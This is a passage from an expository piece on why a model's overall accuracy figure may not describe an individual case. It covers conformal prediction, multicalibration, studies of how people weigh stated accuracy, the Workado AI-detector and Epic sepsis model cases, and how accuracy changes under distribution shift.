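Assumptions can remove the obstacle. According to Tibshirani and colleagues, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exactly the stated coverage at every point if the average outcome is a linear function of the features and the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, lists other exceptions, such as knowing the true distribution, postulating one, or having a case whose exact features have a positive probability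 of recurring. Conditional coverage is also achievable in the limit of unlimited data if the data are smooth enough that similar patients have similar outcomes.

### Coverage for every large group

Barber and colleagues tried a more modest goal, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every group containing at least 5% of patients would have at least 90% coverage, even if no one had specified the group in advance.

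A crude method achieves this by raising average coverage to 1 − αδ, here 99.5%. The sets then leave out the true answer in at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all of these errors fell in a single group making up 5% of cases, the error rate in that group would be at most 0.5% / 5% = 10%.

Barber and colleagues proved that, when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better. The goal covers every possible group, including one of exactly the patients the method gets wrong. Without repeated observations of the same features, data cannot rule out that each patient's features fully determine the outcome. If they do, the patients the method gets wrong might form a group defined by their features. If that group were more than 0.5% of all patients, adding others to bring it up to 5% would give it an error rate above 10%. A method can make the group less clearly defined by sometimes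 returning an empty set at random, but this gains little.

With normally distributed errors of equal spread, a 99.5% interval is about 70% wider than a 90% one. Protecting groups as small as 1% requires 99.9% average coverage, which makes intervals twice as wide as the 90% one. Intervals would have to widen even more for data with more extreme outliers.

Useful intervals are easier to achieve if the guarantee covers only simple groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of groups can divide up in every possible way. For groups defined by distance, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. With ten measurements per patient, it is only 11, and enough data can make useful intervals possible. When the dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of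 training cases, they prove that a slightly stricter version of the guarantee requires intervals as wide as those needed to cover every group. If pixel brightness counts as continuous, the dimension for million-pixel X-rays exceeds that threshold even with 100,000 training images.

### Guarantees for groups named in advance

The simplest alternative is to calibrate each group separately. Suppose a developer has 900 type A cases and 99 type B cases with known answers. The developer computes one cut-off from the type A cases and another from the type B cases, instead of a single cut-off from all 999. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that both groups then have at least 90% coverage on average. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and that the developer can tell which group the new case belongs to.

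Type B sets may have to be much larger, and 99 cases give a rough cut-off. If the cases are independent draws with no tied scores, the sets will usually contain the right answer for between about 83% and 95% of future type B cases, depending on which 99 the developer collected. With fewer than nine cases in a group, the formula gives an infinite cut-off, so the set includes every possible answer.

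A patient who belongs to several groups would have a cut-off from each. Barber and colleagues use the largest cut-off from any group that is big enough. This answers the reference class problem by always choosing the most cautious class, but it makes the prediction sets larger.

The method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that varies the cut-off can also give a more flexible guarantee. One of their examples is a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target. Its prediction sets can have the right average coverage while understating the uncertainty for the most promising drugs, which are the ones the chemists care about. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives the condition that replaces coverage at every point:

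average of h(X) × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0,

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't, and h is a weighting function. If h is 1 for people over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that people over 70 get exactly the promised coverage. If h is a person's age, it rules out a coverage error that steadily rises or falls with age.

The guarantee relies on exchangeable data and holds only for weightings that the developer chose beforehand. Suppose the developer chooses two weightings, one constant and one equal to the patient's age, and patients are equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70. With a 90% target, coverage of 85%, 100% and 85% at those ages meets the guarantee because the errors of −5, +10 and −5 points cancel out under both weightings, even though coverage misses the target at every age. Adding a weighting for each age would fix this, but only if the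 developer thought of it and had enough patients of each age.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to probabilities rather than prediction sets. For every reference class on a list, it requires the model's average estimate to be within a small tolerance of the actual frequency in that class. The classes can overlap, and some, such as "all cases with an estimate of 80%", can depend on the model's own output.

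An algorithm looks for a class where the estimates are too high or too low on average, shifts those estimates by the average error, and repeats. Suppose a model gives every answer a reliability of 92.4%. That is 32.4 points too high for type B cases. Lowering the type B estimates by that amount cuts the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.324², or about 0.01, from 0.070 to 0.060.

Every correction lowers the Brier score by at least a minimum amount, and the score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and classes that each contain at least 5% of cases, that minimum is 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. If the score starts at 0.070 and the developer knows the true frequency in each class, there can be at most about 560 corrections.

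Developers estimate these frequencies from cases drawn independently from the population of interest. The number of cases they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 3.9 for 50 classes and 10.8 for 51,200. But they also need more cases as the rarest class gets rarer, so multicalibration does not avoid the problem of nearly empty groups.

Multicalibration doesn't determine the accuracy figure for a single case either. Suppose a system is right on 600 of 1,000 answers in a class. One model could give each answer a 60% chance of being right, and another could give half of them 90% and the other half 30%. Both average 60%, so both pass, but their estimates differ by 30 percentage points on every answer.

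### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows how to use such a disagreement to improve at least one of the models. The procedure takes the cases where the two estimates differ by more than ε and splits them by which model's estimate is higher. It then checks how often the outcome occurred in the larger group.

In the example, the first model gives 500 of the answers a 60% chance of being right, and the second gives them 90%. If the system was right on 440 of the 500, or 88%, the first model is wrong and its estimates for this group must rise by 28 points. If the system was right on only 300, the second model is wrong. At least one model must be off by 15 points or more, whatever the count. The procedure corrects a model that fails, then repeats the comparison. Every correction makes a model more accurate, so the two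 must soon agree on most cases.

In an example from Roth and Tolbert, two models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and must agree within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that the procedure succeeds. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, leaving out constant factors. The number of cases does not depend on how many features describe each person or how complex the models are, but the procedure requires both sides to accept the same data as a fair, independent sample of the population.

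For this reason, Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less serious for a system that makes many predictions than for a single prediction. A hospital with two conflicting models can test them against each other rather than choose arbitrarily. But models can agree without being informative. If both give every answer a reliability of 92.4%, they already agree, so the procedure would change nothing, and a user with a type B case would still see a figure 32 points too high.

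The data also can't show which estimate is the "true" one. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is 0% or 100%. The records of rain would look the same in both worlds.

Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the few people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The guarantee does not help Kasey directly, but it keeps such cases rare enough that an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever estimate favours the person. Either remedy requires the institution to run both models and act on the disagreement, because Kasey cannot detect it from a single model's figure.

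## Whether people apply an overall score to their own case

A stated accuracy score can mislead people about their own case only if it affects how they treat that case. Researchers measure this effect by giving people the same advice from a model but varying the accuracy score stated with it.

### The same advice with different accuracy figures

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers in the United States to predict, for each of 40 real speed dates, whether one person would want a second date with the other. Participants read a profile that included that person's ratings of the other and made a prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

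Some participants were not told the model's overall accuracy. Others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large dataset. These figures were true because Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored those accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters. They then picked 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions. After the first 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

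The main measure was switching, which is how often participants who first disagreed with the model changed their answer to match it. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching (η²) before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. Both effects were statistically significant. Because η² is a squared measure, the differences between groups roughly halved relative to the spread among individuals. A bonus of $0.10 for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

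Before the feedback, only a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% made people follow the model more. People who read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who had no figure. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people without a figure switched in about 30% of disagreements and ended up agreeing with the model on about 75% of dates. Figures of 90% and 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

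Someone who fully applied the model's accuracy figure to each date would have behaved very differently. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the model's. If the model is 90% accurate, it is right in 86% of their disagreements, so the participant should switch every time unless they know something else about the date. If the model is 60% accurate, it is right in half of their disagreements, so switching doesn't improve the participant's accuracy.

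These averages could include some people who always switched and others who never did. They also can't show whether a participant thought the 90% applied equally to every date or trusted the model more on some dates than on others. The experiment measured how much the number influenced people to adopt the model's answers, and found a weak effect.

### How a few observed cases compete with the stated figure

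If participants had assumed that the 40 dates resembled the test data, the feedback should hardly have mattered. Adding 16 right answers out of 20 to a score of 90% on 500 cases gives 89.6%, and adding them to a score of 60% gives 60.8%. The gap between the two models would still be 29 points. Participants knew that the test set was large, though not that it had 500 cases, and they still gave their own 20 cases far more weight than this calculation does.

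That is sensible for someone who suspects that the test data differ from their own cases, but risky otherwise, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points. Yin and colleagues warn that people may abandon an accurate model after a poor start.

They ran two more experiments to see whether the result depended on the 80%.

| People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of stated accuracy on switching after feedback |
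|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller than before, but significant |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected (p = 0.52) |
| (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Substantial at all three levels |

People who were told a model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 11 of 20 cases right (55%) had good reason to discard the stated figure. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that badly or worse only about once in 17,000 tries. But in the experiment with 1,042 people, stated accuracy still had an effect after a 55% result. Yin and colleagues suspect the effect was easier to detect there because the stated figures, 50% and 90%, were further apart. There may therefore have been an effect among the 757 people too, but one too small to detect in that sample.

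The experiment with 1,042 people also measured the effect of observed accuracy. Everyone saw identical predictions for the last 20 dates, so any differences in switching came from what they had seen or read earlier. People who had seen the model do better followed it more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

Participants seem to have compared the model with themselves. In all ten groups of the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback, even among people who had read "95%" and then saw 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone had just learned that the model was better than they were. The one exception, in the later data, was people who had read "90%" and seen 55%. They did not clearly follow the model more, even if their own accuracy was below 55%.

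Defenders of the overall score recommend that someone with no further information compare the model's average with their own. This doesn't help a participant tell which dates the model will get wrong. But the comparison may explain why feedback raised trust here, while watching a model make mistakes lowered it in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion. The speed-dating participants saw only totals, which favoured the model, and no individual errors.

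Observed accuracy also strongly affected users' trust in other experiments. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Users trusted the more accurate classifiers more, whatever kind of explanation came with the answers. Yin and colleagues describe work by Kun Yu and others on a simulated factory line, where users correctly judged a fault-detection system's accuracy from feedback alone. The system's failures affected their trust more than its successes did.

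### From the average to a single prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, came closer to testing whether people apply the average to each case. They gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and asked after each prediction how likely that prediction was to be right. Participants were told that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and saw it get either 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right. They also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, which was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and always between 80% and 100% for the others.

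Among participants whose model had an observed accuracy of 55%, but who had not yet learned this, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised their estimates by 2.7 points. It would have raised them by 30 points if people had taken the stated accuracy as the chance that each prediction was right. Higher model confidence raised the estimates by 7.2 points. In the supplement, Rechkemmer and Yin report that confidence explained 11.1% of the variation in these estimates and stated accuracy explained 1.6%.

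This is the best evidence here that people don't simply copy an overall score onto their own case. But the experiment may understate the overall score's influence. Participants made their estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score they had just read, so they may have started from that score and adjusted it slightly. A person who trusts the confidence score also has good reason to ignore the overall score, because the confidence score is about their particular prediction.

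Participants' behavior was less consistent with their estimates. Before the feedback, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 points. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that stated accuracy affected people's choices more, and more reliably, than confidence did. But before the feedback, the effect on switching was 0.17 standard deviations for stated accuracy and 0.15 for confidence, with almost the same margin of error, and that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

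The difference is clearer after the feedback. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Measure, after feedback | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that each prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No reliable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
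| Switching to the model's answer | No reliable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No reliable effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

By then, the model's record on 20 dates affected switching about four times as much as its stated accuracy did. A higher stated accuracy increased switching mainly among people who had seen the model do well. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as only the model's estimate.

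But each participant saw confidence scores from only one of the two ranges. The experiment therefore tested whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally unconfident one, not whether they would use a mixture of high and low scores to decide which predictions to follow.

### What people make of a percentage

People sometimes respond to the presence of an accuracy figure more than to its size. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied people trying to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones with a model's help. Stating the model's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the stated figure was 50%, which is no better than guessing. Expressing the figure as a frequency (so many right answers out of so many cases) lowered trust, and a 50% accuracy worded that way had almost the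 same effect as no figure.

Other experiments have not found this effect. In the speed-dating data, people who read that the model was 60% accurate behaved like people who read no accuracy figure. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also about deceptive reviews, reports that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Its participants trusted the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they had some sense of which cases it got wrong.

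Stated accuracy has a weak effect, possibly because people don't understand what the percentage means. He and colleagues tested this by asking 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. One group saw only a system's advice, and another also saw that the system was 75% accurate. The rest saw the figure with an analogy that compared the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or French train timetables.

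Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the advice. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, while participants were right on only 52%, so most participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Their mistakes were split almost evenly between following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

People who knew the subject of the analogy well reported understanding the system better, but He and colleagues did not test this objectively. The group with analogies also made worse decisions, and were right 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw the figure alone and 54% for those who saw neither. People can also carry their opinion of an analogy's subject over to the system, as did one participant who distrusted long-range weather forecasts and decided to distrust the system too. In a second study, 248 people each saw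 all three analogies, and the choice of analogy made no difference to how much they relied on the system.

He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. That would explain why understanding the 75% figure did not help, since people have reason to defer only if they expect to do worse than 75% on their own. The explanation is a guess, because the study did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy. But it fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after learning how poorly they had done themselves.

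The null result at 75% is also less surprising because, in the first speed-dating experiment, stating an accuracy of 70% had no more effect than giving no figure, and because He and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a moderate effect but not a small one.

People may also care about a different score from the one that describes their case. In a 2015 survey study, *How Good is 85%?*, Matthew Kay, Shwetak Patel and Julie Kientz asked people whether a classifier's performance was acceptable in uses such as electricity monitoring. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, people tended to weight recall more heavily than precision, but someone who has just received an alarm needs the precision to judge how likely it is to be right.

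### Judging a model without any figure

Many users never see an accuracy figure or learn which answers were right. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*).

Researchers first had 315 people predict the outcomes of speed dates and rate their own confidence. They then chose 20 dates on which most people gave the same answer and felt sure of it, including some on which most people were wrong. New participants worked through these dates with a model that agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. On the ten dates that followed, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them more.

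A model's agreement with a user is a useful sign of its accuracy if the user is usually right when they feel sure. But agreement is misleading if the model shares the user's biases and makes the same mistakes, because it will then seem excellent to that user.

In another experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. How much participants relied on the model then depended mostly on this figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer mattered. The overall accuracy was a better guide to the model's quality, but Lu and Yin note that it may also have led participants to ignore useful information. When someone has good reason to be sure about a date, the model's disagreement is evidence about that date that the overall accuracy doesn't include.

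### Whether people ask what the figure was based on

A careful user would ask whether the test data resemble their own case. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2018), Ryan Kennedy, Philip Waggoner and Matthew Ward studied what people look for in a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between two options with randomly generated features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered.

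According to Yin and colleagues, people generally paid most attention to the size of the training dataset, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They less often considered how relevant the training data were. This suggests that many people would prefer a tool with a high score and a huge dataset from the wrong population to one with a lower score and a smaller dataset from their own. But the participants compared descriptions of tools and didn't make decisions about real cases.

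The speed-dating experiments do not answer this question because participants were never told how their dates might differ from the test data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under covariate shift, when a test score may no longer be a good guide to a model's accuracy.

### Choosing what to give a language model

Most of these experiments used small classifiers on a single task. A language model can attempt almost anything, so its users also decide which questions to give it. Few published experiments have shown people a current language model's benchmark score and measured what they did next. One of the closest parallels is a 2026 study by Gor and colleagues, in which quiz players decided which AI agents to mute largely by the agents' recent accuracy. However, the players relied on results they had seen themselves.

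*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, examines how people decide what a model can do. It defines a human generalization function, which describes how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes a person's belief about whether it will get another right. Vafa and his colleagues collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks from two collections of benchmark questions. The judgements were regular enough for a computer program to predict how people would generalize.

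A user who acts on these beliefs gives the model only the questions it seems likely to get right. The accuracy that matters to the user is therefore the model's accuracy on the questions they choose to give it. A model that is more accurate overall can be less accurate on the questions its users give it. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, half of which look easy and half hard.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
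|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions that look easy | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy on questions that look hard | 70% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 58% |
| Questions that users give it | All 1,000 | The 500 that look easy |
| Accuracy on those questions | 83% | 96% |

Users who see the stronger model answer a few hard questions correctly conclude that they can trust it with everything. When the weaker model fails at hard questions, its users stop asking it any. The stronger model's users get 170 wrong answers, compared with 20 for the weaker model's users, even though the stronger model is at least as good on both easy and hard questions.

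The stronger model also gives more right answers (830, compared with 480 from the weaker model), so it is the better choice if mistakes do little harm. But if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model leaves its users slightly worse off than using no model (830 − 5 × 170 = −20), while the weaker one gives them a clear benefit (480 − 5 × 20 = 380). Users of the stronger model could get the same benefit by giving it only the questions that look easy, but they give it hard ones too because they have seen it succeed on them.

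Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but users may respond by giving them harder or more important questions. The participants generalized from individual answers, so the study doesn't show whether a benchmark score would have made their choices better or worse.

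## Whether a test score carries over to a new setting

A system's stated accuracy can help people judge their own case only if it roughly holds where they use the system. Independent figures for two widely used products, a detector of AI-written text and a hospital warning system, were much lower than the companies' own.

### An AI-text detector advertised as 98% accurate

The company Workado claimed that its program could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of deceptive advertising. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor tested the program's model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

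The 98.3% was a real test result, but it came from academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, some of it written by AI models whose output was not in the training data. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The lower figure, 53.2%, is the program's sensitivity, meaning the share of AI-written texts it correctly flagged. The FTC used this figure to announce the case, calling 53% the program's accuracy on general-purpose content, and one of its directors compared the program to a coin toss. If half the test texts were by people, and if both figures come from the same test, the program correctly identified about 96% of the human-written ones. Its "AI" verdicts would then be right about 93% of the time, which is the figure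 a student accused of cheating needs. Its "human" verdicts would be right about 67% of the time, which is the figure for a marketer hoping to pass as human.

According to the FTC's order, Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners approved the order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and the order lasts 20 years.

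### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the patient-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the trade outlet Healthcare Innovation, the model was built on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

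Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Hospital Pharmacy Europe mistakenly reported these AUCs as the model's sensitivity, the percentage of sepsis cases it identifies.

Only part of the drop came from the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs, so the two AUCs measure performance on different tasks. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model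 could score well by relying on the doctor's judgment, much as the pneumothorax model scored well by detecting chest drains.

The Michigan figure did not carry over to other hospitals either. In later tests, AUCs ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

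Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same systems.

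| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Risk score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even with a good AUC everywhere, the same output means different things in different places. A risk score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. The AUC also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since the model gives no reliable prediction for them. In Michigan, these patients were nearly a third of all sepsis cases.

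This success provides little evidence about whether scores carry over without local adjustment, because all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it. The alerts may also have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that defined a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own test. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

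### Accuracy on the line

Theory promises little about a model's accuracy on new data. The usual guarantee is

|accuracy in the old setting − accuracy in the new setting| ≤ d,

where d is a distance between the two sets of data, such as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If d is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy in the old setting could have anything from 65% to 100% in the new one.

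Experiments show far more regularity than this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one dot per model.

On most pairs of datasets, the models' plotted scores fell close to a straight line, so models that did better in the old setting also did better in the new one. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models tested on everyday photographs and then on a re-collected version of the same test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and then on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved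 it along the line but not off it.

The line describes how models rank, but their accuracy usually falls in a new setting. Even when researchers rebuilt a famous test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, small differences changed the scores substantially.

The arithmetic of such a line shows how both things can be true. Miller and colleagues first apply the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, because the trends are much straighter on that scale. Suppose the line for some new setting is

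Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.5.

A model with 95% accuracy in the old setting would have 84% in the new one, and a model with 90% would have 74%. The first model is still more accurate, but a user who relied on the 95% would expect one error in 20 and get about one in six. As *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out, anyone who knows the line can use it to predict a model's new accuracy from its old one. But drawing the line directly requires collecting correct answers in the new setting and testing several models there.

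Accuracy on the line therefore helps a hospital choose between two models more than it helps a patient decide how far to trust one of them. Even for choosing models, this correlation may reflect little more than some models being better overall. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually worsening conditions such as snow, found that larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on ordinary images fully explained this advantage. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) calls this kind of correlation trivial for language models and removes it before testing whether success on one unfamiliar test set predicts success on another.

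Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, and the most serious one is medical. They trained models to find tumour tissue on microscope slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so a buyer could not have known from the 95% how accurate a model would be at the new hospital.

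### Subsets where better models do worse

Models that score higher on the original test can also score higher on a new dataset overall, but lower on some groups within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a search method called OODSelect. A spurious correlation is a link that helps a model in one setting but not in another, such as the link between severe illness and a mark that one hospital prints on the X-rays of its sickest patients. OODSelect does not need labels for cues like this mark.

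1. Train a large number of varied models on data from the old setting. For chest X-rays there were 1,800.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the old setting.
3. Run every model on every case from the new setting, and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
4. Choose a subset size, S, and give each new case a weight between 0 and 1. A computer then adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

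   correlation(old accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ × (S − total weight)².

The first term favours cases that better models get wrong more often than worse models do. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The fifth step is to recompute the correlation on the chosen cases, using models that were not used in the search.

The X-rays in the new setting came from a hospital that was not in any of the training datasets, and the task was to say whether an image showed anything abnormal. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between accuracy in the old and new settings was 0.86. For a subset of 55,000, the correlation is −0.60 in the paper's plot but −0.46 in the full results in its appendix. The appendix also gives −0.83 for 50,000 images, so the correlation is strongly negative for 70% of the images whichever figure for 55,000 is right.

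A model can do worse than another on most of the patients and still score higher overall, as invented figures show.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 77% of patients | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the other 23% | 40% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 79% |

A hospital that compared only the bottom row would switch to the stronger model, and about three-quarters of its patients would get slightly worse predictions.

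Reversals were much smaller, or less certain, on some of the other datasets. For each of these datasets, the table gives the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed, meaning a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| New setting | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
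|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
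| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the online comments. At hospital 5 and on the sketches, however, the rank correlation is positive, so most models kept roughly their usual order and a few outliers probably produced the reversal. The camera-trap result also depends on the measure. On a smaller subset of 1,000 photographs, the correlation is −0.77 but the rank correlation is only −0.22 (standard error 0.18).

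### Whether the search created the reversals

With tens of thousands of images to choose from, a computer can always find some on which good models happened to fail. If the reversal were only luck, it should disappear when other models are tested on the same images. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models for the search and another 20% to choose the best version of it, then computed the correlations above from the remaining 20%. Many of the models in that last group were close relatives of those used in the search, so the researchers also tried keeping each family of models within a single group. The reversal on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

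Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not cause a reversal. The 55,000 images that most models got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty does not cause a reversal on the X-rays either. Among the hardest few hundred, the correlation was zero because nearly every model failed. The evidence from Hospital 5 is again weaker. Its 2,500 hardest images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the subset of that size from the search, so difficulty may explain much of the result there.

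These checks use new models but the same images. They show that the reversal holds consistently for the chosen X-rays, but not that a doctor could tell whether the next patient's X-ray belongs with them. The chosen images differ slightly from the rest in some recognisable ways. For example, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images. Running the same search on X-rays from the original hospitals would also be useful, because an equally large reversal there would mean that the change of hospital was not the cause.

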